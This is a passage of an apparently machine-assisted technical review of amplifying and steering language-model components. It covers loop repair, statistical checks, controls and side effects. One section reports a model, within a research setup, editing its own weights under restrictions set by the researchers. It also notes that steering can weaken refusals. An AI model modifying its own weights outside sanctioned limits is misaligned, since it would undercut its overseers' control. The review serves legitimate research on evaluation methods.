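The random direction hardly helped, so the choice of direction matters. The gains on the real benchmarks were similarly large. Scores rose from 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH-500, from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K, and from 21.0% to 62.3% on IFEval, which tests instruction following.

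The gain on IFEval is a reason to doubt that the edit strengthened a mathematical skill. The increase in finished answers explains the gains better. Before the edit, only 7% of the MATH-500 answers finished within the limit, which held the score near that level regardless of the model's ability. After the edit, 67% finished. Takehi and colleagues also gave Astra another small model, Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that its score went from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

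Maier also notes that Takehi and colleagues ran Astra only once for each budget. With 25 test runs instead of 50, Astra's edit brought the MATH-500 score to just 14.1%. Readers can reproduce the successful edit from the published files, but a single attempt doesn't show how often Astra would find such an edit.

### Different edits with the same effect

Two later studies found other repairs that worked about as well as Astra's edit to the 128 neurons. If those neurons were the cause of the loops, a successful repair should involve them.

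Barry kept Astra's layers but replaced its trial-and-error search with a calculation. The edit adds $(v \cdot n)\,u$ to the stream at each token, where *n* lists the neurons' activations and *v* has one number per neuron. Barry labelled tokens from the model's own answers as looping or productive, then looked for the smallest *v*, measured by the sum of its absolute values, that satisfies

$$v \cdot n \le -\delta \ \text{ on looping tokens}, \qquad |v \cdot n| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ on productive tokens}$$

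The first condition requires a push of at least δ away from looping, and the second limits the disturbance to normal reasoning. No *v* meets every condition exactly, so the method allows violations but penalises them. Minimising the sum of absolute values sets most entries to zero, so the calculation determines which neurons to change as well as their strengths. Barry then kept only eight neurons per layer. Solving the problem takes about a minute, whereas Astra spent about eight hours choosing the neurons and their strengths.

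In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave the same task to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Claude edited the part of the model that produces the logits and did not change the loop direction. Its edits changed the logits of two tokens, "Wait" and the marker that ends the model's reasoning. They also scaled the final normalisation, which shrinks the differences between all the logits. This scaling is equivalent to sampling at a higher temperature, and the added randomness gives the model more chances to leave a loop. For example, a token that trails the leader by 2 logits is 0.14 times as likely as the leader. Multiplying both logits by 0.8 makes it 0.20 times as likely.

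| Edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after | GSM8K after | IFEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, 64 neurons per layer | 7.9% | 48.1% | 67.1% | 62.3% |
| The same edit, retested by Barry | 7.0% | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| Eight neurons per layer, Astra's direction | 7.0% | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% |
| Eight neurons per layer, automatic direction | 7.0% | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |
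| Claude, at the output | 6.7% | 58.1% | 68.2% | 54.2% |

Kundu also tested the scaled normalisation alone, which brought the MATH-500 score to between 20.9% and 22.1%. This change accounts for about 30% of Claude's gain on MATH-500 and nearly all of its gain on IFEval. A user could get the same effect by changing the sampling temperature, without editing any weights. Claude's edits didn't help Gemma 3 270M.

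The gains therefore don't depend on particular neurons or even particular layers. After each successful edit, the model more often stops and answers.

*A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026), a post from a team at UC San Diego, argues that Astra's edit is really activation steering. The formula supports this, since the edit always adds the same vector *u*. But its strength, $v \cdot n$, depends on the neurons' activations, whereas COMPASS adds its vectors at a fixed strength. The edit is therefore weaker on ordinary text, where the chosen neurons are less active. The team made the edit more effective by training the part that sets the strength. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a much better direction than the model's own long answers. Barry's results partly agree, since the automatic direction, which came from the model's answers, scored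 about 4 points lower on MATH-500 and GSM8K.

### A model that edited itself

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-27B edit its own weights. They gave the model access to those weights and its graded answers to practice problems, and let it run itself up to 20 times. Their software blocked gradients. It also blocked changes to the final normalisation and the output layer, and any edit that only rescaled a whole matrix, because these changes could act like a change in sampling temperature. Claude's edit to the smaller model would have broken these rules.

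This model's main problem was also unfinished answers. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, 80.5% of its answers to the practice problems were cut off, but 96% of the finished ones were right. Anyone planning to amplify components for reasoning could first count how many of the wrong answers are unfinished. If most are, an edit that makes the model stop sooner can raise the score without improving its reasoning.

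In one session, the model produced an edit much like Astra's. It averaged its activations at layer 8 over 20 answers that finished, did the same for 20 that didn't, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. It then removed 5% of that direction from the layer's two output matrices, one for attention and one for the MLP. Its earlier attempts, in later layers, had mostly lowered accuracy.

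On the practice problems used to develop the edit, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 29.6%. On 490 new problems with eight answers each, it rose only from 57.2% to 58.3%. The model could use four times as many tokens on the new problems, so finishing early mattered less. Choosing the edit on the practice problems probably also inflated the gain on them.

The 6.6-point gain in the abstract came from a different edit. Fan and colleagues ran eight more sessions, each starting from the original weights. This time, their software tested each proposed edit once on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew its edit in five sessions and submitted one in the other three. The best edit raised accuracy on the 490 new problems to 63.8%, and another raised it to 61.3%. Both gains are far too large to be due to chance.

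The best edit added 0.5 to the time-step bias in every linear-attention layer, rather than targeting particular components. These layers keep a running summary of earlier tokens instead of attending to each token separately, and in this design a higher bias makes the summary fade faster. This could plausibly weaken repetition loops, because the model retains less of the text it is repeating. Fewer answers ran out of tokens after the change. In one example, the original model had repeated a single sentence 549 times.

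A uniform change gained 6.6 points, while an edit aimed at one direction in one layer gained 1.1. The comparison isn't controlled, because the later sessions could test up to four edits side by side and had the extra check. But it doesn't support the idea that the larger gain required finding the right component.

Finding the right component did matter in another experiment. Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the model by overwriting eight rows of one MLP output matrix with strong noise, which cut its accuracy on 200 problems from 58.5% to zero. They told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupt. It compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median and found a ratio of 1,397 in layer 30. No other matrix had a ratio above 162.

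The model flagged nearly all layers as corrupted and capped the extreme weights in the damaged matrix and 19 others. This restored the copy's accuracy to 33.0%. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%, so the 19 unnecessary changes had lowered it by 22 points.

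## Checking that the chosen components cause the gain

Suppose a researcher amplifies five heads and accuracy rises. The rise may be luck. It may also be real but depend little on the choice of heads, because amplifying other heads, improving the prompt or tuning another method by the same amount would have raised accuracy just as much. To check for luck, the researcher needs a record of which answers changed. To check whether the choice of heads mattered, the researcher has to run the model again with one of these alternatives instead.

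### Eleven more right answers

The five heads that Su and colleagues scaled raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's GSM8K score of 84.6% by 0.83 points, or 11 of the 1,319 test questions. Treat each question as a random draw from a large pool of similar ones. A score of *p* on *n* questions then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.846 \times 0.154}{1319}} \approx 0.0099$$

or about 1 point. A different set of 1,319 questions could easily move the unmodified model's score by more than 0.83 points.

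Comparing the gain with this error is too strict, though, because both versions of the model answered the same questions. An unusually hard set would have lowered both scores. Only the answers that changed carry information about the intervention. Let *r* be the number of wrong answers that scaling repaired and *b* the number of right answers that it broke. If scaling has no real effect, each changed answer is equally likely to be a repair or a break, so *r* − *b* averages zero with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{r+b}$. The paired test, known as McNemar's test, divides one by the other:

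$$z = \frac{r-b}{\sqrt{r+b}}$$

Su and colleagues report only the totals. If scaling repaired 60 answers and broke 49 (invented numbers), then *z* is 11/√109, or about 1.05. Chance alone would produce a difference that large, in either direction, about three times in ten. If scaling repaired 20 and broke 9, the gain is the same but *z* is 2.04, just above the usual threshold of 1.96. Llama's gain passes that threshold only if scaling changed at most 31 answers, while Gemma-7B's gain of 31 answers passes with up to about 250 changes. Publishing *r* and *b* would show whether each gain passes, without another run of the model.

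A real gain this small is also hard to confirm. If about 8% of answers change, as in the first example, a researcher needs about 9,300 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of 0.83 points. That is about seven times the size of GSM8K's test set.

The results of methods that train weights also depend on the random seed. In Prakash and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation across three seeds was as high as 1.8 points. The paired test on a single trained model does not measure this variation.

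### The best of many settings

The paired test also assumes a single comparison fixed in advance, but a researcher chooses the components, the amplification factor, the layer and sometimes a direction. If the researcher tries many combinations on the test questions and reports the best, they will usually report a gain, even if none of the combinations really improves accuracy.

The size of this false gain is easy to estimate. Suppose every setting changes 109 answers at random, so that each gain has a standard deviation σ of √109/1,319, or 0.79 points. Suppose also that the gains of any two settings have a correlation of ρ, since factors of 1.3 and 1.4 will change many of the same answers. If the gains follow a normal distribution, the best of *K* settings averages

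$$\sigma\,\sqrt{1-\rho}\;e_K$$

where $e_K$ is the average of the largest of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution (1.54 for ten draws).

| Settings tried | Average best gain, uncorrelated | Average best gain, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.92 points | 0.65 points |
| 10 | 1.22 points | 0.86 points |
| 20 | 1.48 points | 1.05 points |
| 100 | 1.98 points | 1.40 points |

The best of ten useless settings with a correlation of 0.5 would therefore show a slightly larger gain than Llama's. Su and colleagues may have tuned their factor on other questions, so this shows only what a search on the test set could do.

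Small test sets make the problem much worse. Lee and colleagues searched through 1,024 heads using about 50 questions. If removing a head changed ten answers, each equally likely to go from wrong to right or from right to wrong, the chance that all ten would become right is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. On average, one head in that model would then appear to raise accuracy by 20 points through luck. Their requirement that a head have the same effect at two input lengths gives some protection.

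The standard way to avoid selection bias is to make every choice on separate validation questions and run the test set once. Huang and colleagues did this for their acoustic neurons and also published the test scores of all 16 settings they considered. Choosing the setting with the best test score would have added 2.7 points for Audio-Flamingo-3, 3.2 for Qwen2.5-Omni and nothing for Kimi-Audio. Their gains ranged from 9.7 to 25.7 points, so selection could not have produced most of them.

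Luck is harder to rule out when only a few settings work. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) reports strong gains in a narrow range of layers and strengths, surrounded by settings with small or harmful effects. Noise can also produce an isolated peak, so it matters that the researchers used validation data to pick the settings. The same caution applies to the 70.3% gain that Akhtar and colleagues report for GPT-2, because it is one result out of 24,192 experiments.

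### Controls and what they rule out

Once a gain looks real, researchers can use controls to test other explanations for it. Each control changes one thing about the original intervention and keeps the rest as similar as possible. If the control does as well as the original, the explanation in the right-hand column has not been ruled out.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The same number of random components from the same layers | Any components at that depth would do |
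| The whole layer | The layer matters, but the choice within it doesn't |
| All components | There was no need to select components |
| A random direction of the same size | Any disturbance that large helps |
| The reversed direction | The sign of the push doesn't matter |
| A better prompt | Asking for the behaviour works as well |
| Another method with the same tuning effort | The gain comes from the search for good settings |

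The paired test applies here too, but it should compare the selected heads with the control instead of the unmodified model. Amplifying the selected heads may give a statistically significant gain over the unmodified model while amplifying random heads narrowly misses significance, even if the two gains are almost the same.

Comparing the chosen components with random ones is the most direct check on the selection, but a single random set is unreliable. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images as well as text. They used 12 versions of an attention score, each to find a set of 100 heads that attend to the relevant part of an image. They then forced each set to attend either to the quarter of the image with the right answer or to a quarter with a wrong one, and measured the difference in the right answer's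 probability between the two cases. The 12 sets scored between −0.30 and 0.17. Random sets from the same layers scored between −0.34 and 0.84, so a single random set could have scored below all 12 chosen sets or above all of them.

Their remedy is to draw many random sets and rank the selected set among them. If *b* of *R* random sets score at least as high as the selected one, then

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

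With one random set, *p* can't fall below 0.5, and with 20 it can't fall below 0.048. Even 20 is too few for testing 12 sets at once, because the Holm correction, which guards against chance findings across many tests, multiplies the smallest of the 12 *p*-values by 12. Kadir and Sonntag therefore drew 250 random sets for their two strongest candidates, which lowers the minimum *p* to 0.004, or 0.048 after the correction.

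None of the 12 sets steered the model significantly better than its random sets. But when Kadir and Sonntag blocked heads from attending to the image at all, two candidate sets lowered the right answer's probability far more than any of the 250 random sets, so the model did rely on these heads. The steering moved practically all of each head's attention to one quarter of the image, and Kadir and Sonntag limit their conclusion to steering of that strength. Weaker steering might have revealed a difference between the candidate and random sets.

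In other cases, the choice of components clearly matters. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) steered individual activations in Gemma-2-9B on commonsense and mathematics questions. Average accuracy was 83.96% with the paper's selection rule, 83.12% with a simpler rule that compares activations on contrasting examples, and 79.08% with randomly chosen activations. The paper's rule therefore beat random selection by nearly 5 points, but the simpler rule by less than 1.

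A control also needs to be tuned as carefully as the method it is compared with. A factor that suits 50 neurons may be far too strong for a layer of 5,120, so when Huang and colleagues amplified a whole layer, they chose a new factor for it on their validation clips, but accuracy still didn't rise. The same applies to prompts and rival training methods. If a new method gets a hundred trials and the baseline gets one, part of the difference between them comes from the 99 extra trials. For reasoning tasks, the prompt seems to be the most important control, based on the chain-of-thought scores beside those of Dutta and colleagues.

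Steering a model in a random direction can also change its output. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the open model OLMo towards or away from social events in the stories it wrote. At one strength, a random direction lowered the rate of such events by 6.6 percentage points compared with no steering. The intended direction raised the rate by 23.7 points compared with the random one, which implies a rise of only about 17 points over the unsteered model. A paper should therefore give both comparisons. The study used only one random direction, which it describes as a limited control because another might behave differently.

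### Does localisation predict where a change will work?

Controls test one selection at a time, so they don't show whether components with higher localisation scores generally respond better to intervention. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this for facts and found almost no relationship.

They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly, such as the country where the Autonomous University of Madrid is located. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject's tokens so that the model could no longer complete the fact, restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers, and measured how much of the right answer's probability this recovered. They then used ROME, an editing method that rewrites one MLP layer's output matrix, to make the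 model give a false answer such as "Sweden". They tried the edit at each of nine layers and scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability.

Tracing results barely helped predict whether an edit would succeed. If a fact is stored where tracing finds it, edits there should work best. But at layer 6, the usual place to edit this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

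Tracing added little to predictions of edit success, even when there was plenty of variation to explain. ROME's edits alone may have left little to predict, since their average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals. Across all the combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. One of the goals was to amplify a fact by training the weights to make an already correct answer more probable, and tracing was nearly useless there too. It helped most when the researchers edited the model to answer correctly despite the noise, which is almost the tracing experiment itself.

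Hase and colleagues accept that tracing measures where the model carries a fact while processing a prompt, but they argue that where a change is most effective is a separate question. They suggest that the two can differ because an edit at one layer can override what other layers have added to the residual stream. They tested only MLP layers in two older models, on short factual prompts.

Output scaling may also depend more on localisation than these edits do, because it can only enlarge what a component already writes, whereas ROME can write a new vector at almost any layer. The result applies more directly to steering directions and trained weights than to output scaling.

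### Random heads with better vectors

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found the same problem with attention heads. They repeated Inference-Time Intervention on Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, using the 16 heads whose probes best separated true from false answers. Steering these heads with the original method gave significantly better answers than steering random sets of 16 (*p* = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), so the selection passed the usual control.

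Wang and Veitch then trained the added vectors to favour true answers over false ones, instead of computing them from average activations. Training vectors for the same random heads often worked as well as training them for the selected heads, and about as well as training them for every head. They also tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five were enough on their own, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

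The original control probably favoured the selected heads. Where a probe is inaccurate, the difference between average activations is mostly noise, so the random heads received poor vectors. A fairer control would refit the vector and its strength for each random set.

Wang and Veitch restricted which heads a trained edit could write through, but the edit's strength at each token depended on the outputs of all the heads in the layer. An edit at a random head could therefore still use information from a selected head in the same layer. The selected heads also kept a small advantage over random ones when the model ranked fixed answers instead of writing its own.

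Some abilities may depend on more than a few attention heads. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested function vectors, which combine the outputs of selected heads to make a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. Relatively few heads were enough to translate well into English, but translating from English worked better with 64 or 128 heads than with 32 or fewer. For a task like translating from English, scaling five heads might fail even if a search had ranked every head correctly.

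### Wrong signs in five models

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, November 2026) reports a test with predictions fixed in advance. The researchers gave five models two tasks, determinants of 4 × 4 matrices and integration by parts, and studied solutions in which one wrong plus or minus sign spoiled otherwise correct arithmetic. They converted the residual stream after each layer into logits at the point where the model wrote the sign, and found the layer where the written sign's lead was largest. That layer was in the last quarter of the network for 70% to 100% of errors, depending on the model and task.

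The researchers then subtracted a "minus" direction at a few late layers in new solutions where the model had mistakenly written a minus. This flipped between 4% and 93% of the signs. As they had predicted, Phi-4 had the highest share of late peaks (97% and 100% on the two tasks) and the lowest share of flips (about 4% on both).

Many components can be responsible even when the peak is late. About 15 late layers in Phi-4 contributed to the sign, and on determinants the leading sign was typically 17.8 logits ahead. A localisation score that measured how many layers contributed, or just the size of the lead, might have predicted that Phi-4 would be hard to steer. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that subtraction works on layers that always push towards a minus and fails on layers that strengthen whichever sign is ahead. Llama-3.3-70B doesn't fit this account, because its main layer strengthens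 whichever sign is ahead, yet it was one of the easiest models to steer.

In their random-direction control, vectors of the same size flipped only 1 sign in 923. But when they applied the "minus" direction to already correct solutions, it also flipped 131 of Llama's 138 correct minus signs on determinants. The direction removed minus signs whether or not they were mistakes. Comparing it with a random direction could not have revealed this, so any study of accuracy also needs to run the intervention on questions the model already gets right. Those runs supply the *b* in the paired test.

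The main amplification studies differ widely in the controls they report. A dash marks a control that doesn't apply.

| Study | Random components | Whole layer or all components | Random or reversed direction | Rival method or prompt | How the researchers chose settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues, GSM8K | None | None | – | None | Grid search, questions not stated |
| Akhtar and colleagues | None | None | – | None | Sweep of 2,016 settings per task |
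| Huang and colleagues | Three random sets | One whole layer | – | Three other interventions | 190 clips from another dataset |
| Dutta and colleagues | Same layers, one model and benchmark | None | Both | Chain-of-thought prompt, two steering methods | 300 separate problems |
| Prakash and colleagues | None | All components | – | LoRA | 400 validation questions |

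## Side effects on other abilities

An intervention can pass every control in the previous section and still make the model worse at something else. The main amplification studies checked for this only narrowly. SEAL's factors lowered LongChat's MMLU score by less than half a point, and Constructive Circuit Amplification did about as little damage, but Akhtar and colleagues reported that amplifying arithmetic neurons made the model worse at poetry. Researchers have tested steering directions much more broadly and found side effects on many abilities and behaviours.

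### How a change spreads

Every layer after an amplified head takes the altered residual stream as input, so amplification also affects components that nobody selected. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) gives an idea of how many can respond. It damaged retrieval heads in models of several sizes and measured how the outputs of the other heads changed. The number of heads that accounted for 90% of the response favouring the right answer was one in a model with 1 billion parameters and 34 in a model with 12 billion.

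Preventing such responses in the larger model lowered the right answer's logit by about 0.30, although the net response of all the remaining heads contributed only 0.07. Part of the difference may come from heads that responded in the opposite direction. The experiment damaged components rather than amplifying them, but later heads read the residual stream in the same way in both cases. What they read also matters. Goel, Kauvar and Turner report in *Circuits Updates* (2026) that a feature's downstream connections predict whether steering it will change a model's behaviour.

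A component can also serve several tasks. When Su and colleagues reversed the output of five heads associated with San Francisco (*s* = −1) and asked Gemma-2-2b-it for five cities in California, the model's list included New York City, London and Chicago. The heads seem to have carried some of the model's knowledge of California as well as the name of one city.

### Very large factors

Because of normalisation, a larger output from one head shrinks everything else that the next layer reads, and very large factors take this to an extreme. Let *a* be the output of the amplified head and *b* everything else in the stream. If the model divides the stream by its length (up to a constant), the next layer reads

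$$\frac{b + s\,a}{\lVert b + s\,a \rVert} = \frac{b/s + a}{\lVert b/s + a \rVert}$$

As *s* grows, *b*/*s* shrinks towards zero and the whole expression approaches $a/\lVert a \rVert$. Only the direction of the head's output remains. Suppose, for example, that *b* is ten times as long as *a* and perpendicular to it:

| Factor *s* | Size of everything else after normalisation | Size of the amplified output after normalisation |
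|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.100 |
| 1.4 | 0.990 | 0.139 |
| 2 | 0.981 | 0.196 |
| 10 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.995 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.000 |

When *s* is 1.4, everything except the amplified heads' output shrinks by only about half a percent. When *s* is 10,000, the rest has practically disappeared. Later layers can't restore it, because their inputs are normalised and their outputs therefore stay about the same size however large *s* becomes. The logits then depend only on the amplified heads' output.

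Normalisation could explain an odd result from SAMI. Su and colleagues tried amplifying concepts in Gemma-2-2b-it by factors of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and chose 10,000. The model then repeated the amplified concept. When asked for five Californian cities, it named Los Angeles and then wrote "San Francisco (known for its Golden Gate Bridge and Golden Gate Park)" four times. Su and colleagues don't attribute the repetition to normalisation, so the link is an inference.

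The model also still introduced the list sensibly and began with another city, so it hadn't quite reached the limit. This is possibly because Gemma 2 models normalise each attention layer's output before adding it to the stream. A head amplified before that step can outweigh the other heads in its layer, but the layer's total contribution stays bounded. On such models, multiplying a head's output weights therefore differs from multiplying what the head adds to the stream.

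### Links between unrelated components

Amplification can also strengthen connections that normally do nothing. The residual stream is too narrow to give every component its own direction, so what one component writes overlaps slightly with what many others read. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied these accidental connections in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, and Anthropic researchers found them in a trained transformer in August 2026.

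In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer model with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a stream of 256 entries. They multiplied its matrices to get a weight for every direct link between tokens, positions, learned features and logits. The model has 2.9 million parameters but about 331 million of these links.

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the token "E" should follow "IN", but the strongest direct link from "IN" to any next token goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This link does little harm because other parts of the model outweigh it. Its effect on the output is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective links from "IN". Many other links also have little effect. Removing the least effective 70% raised the model's loss by only about 0.01, compared with a final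 training loss of about 3.3.

Turner and colleagues did not test amplification, and their model has no normalisation. Amplification may still be risky, because scaling a component multiplies all its direct links, including the accidental ones, while the contributions that counteract them stay the same. If an accidental link adds 1 logit to a token that trails by 3, scaling the component by more than 4 would put that token ahead, assuming nothing else changes.

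### What broad evaluations of steering found

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure side effects systematically. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29, MMLU accuracy stayed fairly stable between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range.

Other behaviours changed even within the safer range. Moving a feature for discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the rate of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration itself changed it by only 3.9%. The researchers produced these effects by adding a constant to the residual stream. They left it to future work to test multiplying active features, which is closer to amplification.

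Later studies differ on how much steering harms accuracy. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a request such as "be funny" into a set of feature changes. Across 14 requests and 171 MMLU questions, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 46.3% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and from 85.5% to 73.4% on a 70-billion-parameter one. Putting the request in the prompt instead changed the model's style less but didn't lower accuracy. Sprejer and colleagues tested only the default strength, and they marked answers without the required tag as wrong, so some of the loss may come from broken formatting.

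By contrast, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five methods on three models and found average changes below 2% on reasoning tests. They first discarded any setting that shifted the next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by an average Kullback–Leibler divergence above 0.1. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled. Differences in how strongly the studies intervened may therefore explain much of their disagreement.

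Reasoning also changed the least of everything measured. Moral and political judgements, and social behaviours such as agreeing too readily with the user, changed by more than 10% on Llama-3.1-8B and by about 5% on the other two models. Steering against hallucination moved political answers to the left by as much as 28% in one model and to the right by as much as 25% in another.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) mapped how steering one behaviour affects others, using 67 behaviours in three models. They steered each behaviour at five strengths, generated about 128,000 answers per model, and had another model rate every answer for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested were linked, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. Where a link was significant, steering typically changed the rating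 by 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 points for random directions.

A single pattern, in which steered models became either more elaborate or more terse, explained about 64% of the variation. This fits the earlier evidence that many accuracy gains come from longer answers, although differences in length itself accounted for at most 19% of the measured links.

The similarity between two steering directions is a poor predictor of these effects. It explained at most 23% of the variation, partly because the effects aren't symmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

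*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, using a range of strengths and eleven measures of side effects. No activation steering method made the models express the target concept more strongly than a prompt did without also causing more side effects on average. This held for more than 99% of a million random weightings of the eleven measures, and for about 90% when the weightings emphasised only a few measures. Some of the damage may have been unavoidable, because the models had to mention a concept even when it had nothing to do with the question.

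Weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated benchmarks. On MMLU, some of the smaller model's gains vanished or became losses when the researchers reversed the steering direction, so those gains didn't come just from disturbing the model slightly.

Of the 23 methods, only AUSteer, from *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, multiplies selected activations. It is one of the training-free methods, which generally had worse trade-offs. This is only weak evidence about scaling a few heads by 1.2 or 1.4, which none of these studies tested.

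### What to test

Anyone who amplifies components can measure most side effects with existing benchmarks and a few hundred ordinary prompts:

| Measure | For an intervention meant to improve arithmetic |
|---|---|
| Nearby abilities | Algebra, counting, copying numbers from a text |
| Distant abilities | Factual recall, translation, code, following instructions |
| Fluency | Ratings of open-ended answers and the share of repeated phrases |
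| Answer length | Average tokens and the share of answers cut off at the limit |
| Calibration | The gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy |
| Refusals | Refusal rates on harmless and on harmful requests |

Nearby abilities need the most careful testing because they are the most likely to share components with the target. For the copying head in the pens example, subtraction questions would test a nearby ability. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, recommend testing nearby abilities under altered conditions too. They steered models to rely more on a passage in the prompt when it contradicted what the models had learned. The models still answered well without a passage, but irrelevant passages misled them more often.

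Measuring fluency requires more than one metric. Researchers often use perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict a text, but a sentence repeated twenty times is also easy to predict and can score well. Counting repeated phrases detects this kind of repetition.

Amplification can change a model's calibration without changing its answers. Suppose a model always favors one of two options by 1 logit, which corresponds to 73% confidence, and is right 73% of the time. If amplification doubles this lead, confidence rises to 88% while accuracy stays at 73%. To measure the gap, a researcher can group answers by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the differences, weighted by group size. None of the eleven measures Yang and colleagues used assesses calibration.

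Scaling safety-related heads can weaken a model's refusals, so the tests should include refusals even when the goal is to improve arithmetic. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* that steering a model towards refusal made it reject harmless requests more often and lowered its benchmark scores. The scores fell even though the model refused none of the benchmark questions, so a normal refusal rate on a benchmark doesn't rule out other damage.

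All of these tests should cover several strengths, such as 0.8, 1.2, 1.4 and 2 for a chosen factor of 1.4, to show whether the chosen factor is close to the point where performance drops sharply. That point can differ between tasks. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, the 3-billion-parameter model failed on text strings after 200 heads of one type were switched off, but failed on the ends of lines only after 400 were. To save compute, testers can first apply Siu and colleagues' filter to ordinary prompts, then run the full set of tests only on the factors that pass. Amplification is most fairly compared with a prompt that produces the same gain on the target task.

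### What an unchanged average can hide

Amplification can make a model much worse at one subject without lowering its average accuracy. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 100 of them about law. If amplification spoils 30 right answers about law and corrects 30 wrong answers on other subjects, the average stays the same, but accuracy on law falls by 30 points. In practice, amplifying Kimi-Audio's acoustic neurons raised its average score, but its accuracy on emotion collapsed.

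Reporting the number of corrected answers *r* and spoiled answers *b* for each subject reveals such changes. To combine scores from *K* different tests, Siu and colleagues square each change before averaging:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(y_k^{\text{after}} - y_k^{\text{before}}\big)^2}$$

With this formula, a 5-point gain on one test and a 5-point loss on another give 5 instead of zero. It still misses changes that cancel within a single test, and it counts improvements as side effects.

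An average score can also improve because of an unintended effect. Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, steered models away from social stereotypes. In models that had not been fine-tuned, this suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended. In fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotypes, but the overall scores did not show this.

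### How small a loss a benchmark can detect

A small benchmark can miss a substantial loss. If a share *c* of the answers changes between right and wrong, the smallest loss that the paired test has an 80% chance of detecting on *n* questions is roughly

$$2.8\,\sqrt{\frac{c}{n}}$$

| Test | Questions | Detectable loss if 10% of answers change | Detectable loss if 30% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the smaller MMLU subjects | 100 | 8.9 points | 15.3 points |
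| Three questions per MMLU subject | 171 | 6.8 points | 11.7 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 4.0 points | 6.9 points |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 3.1 points | 5.4 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 2.4 points | 4.2 points |
| All of MMLU | 14,042 | 0.7 points | 1.3 points |

Ruling out a 1-point loss requires a benchmark the size of the full MMLU and an intervention that changes few answers. Checking each subject separately requires far more questions and a correction for multiple tests.

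Finding no significant loss is weak evidence that abilities were preserved when the test is small. Goyal and Daumé used 500 questions per benchmark and concluded that steering largely preserved general abilities. But in three of their 20 combinations of model and method, MMLU accuracy fell by 7 or 8 points, which was not significant in their analysis. In a simple comparison of two scores on 500 questions, a drop of just over 6 points would be significant, so their conclusion also depended on the choice of statistical test.

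It is more informative to decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable, then check whether the data rule out a larger one. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy is approximately

$$\frac{r-b}{n} \pm \frac{1.96\,\sqrt{r+b}}{n}$$

If amplification corrects 60 out of 1,000 answers and makes another 60 wrong, the estimated change in accuracy is zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to +2.1 percentage points. This rules out a loss of 3 points but not a loss of 2.

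## Whether gains carry over to new data, tasks and models

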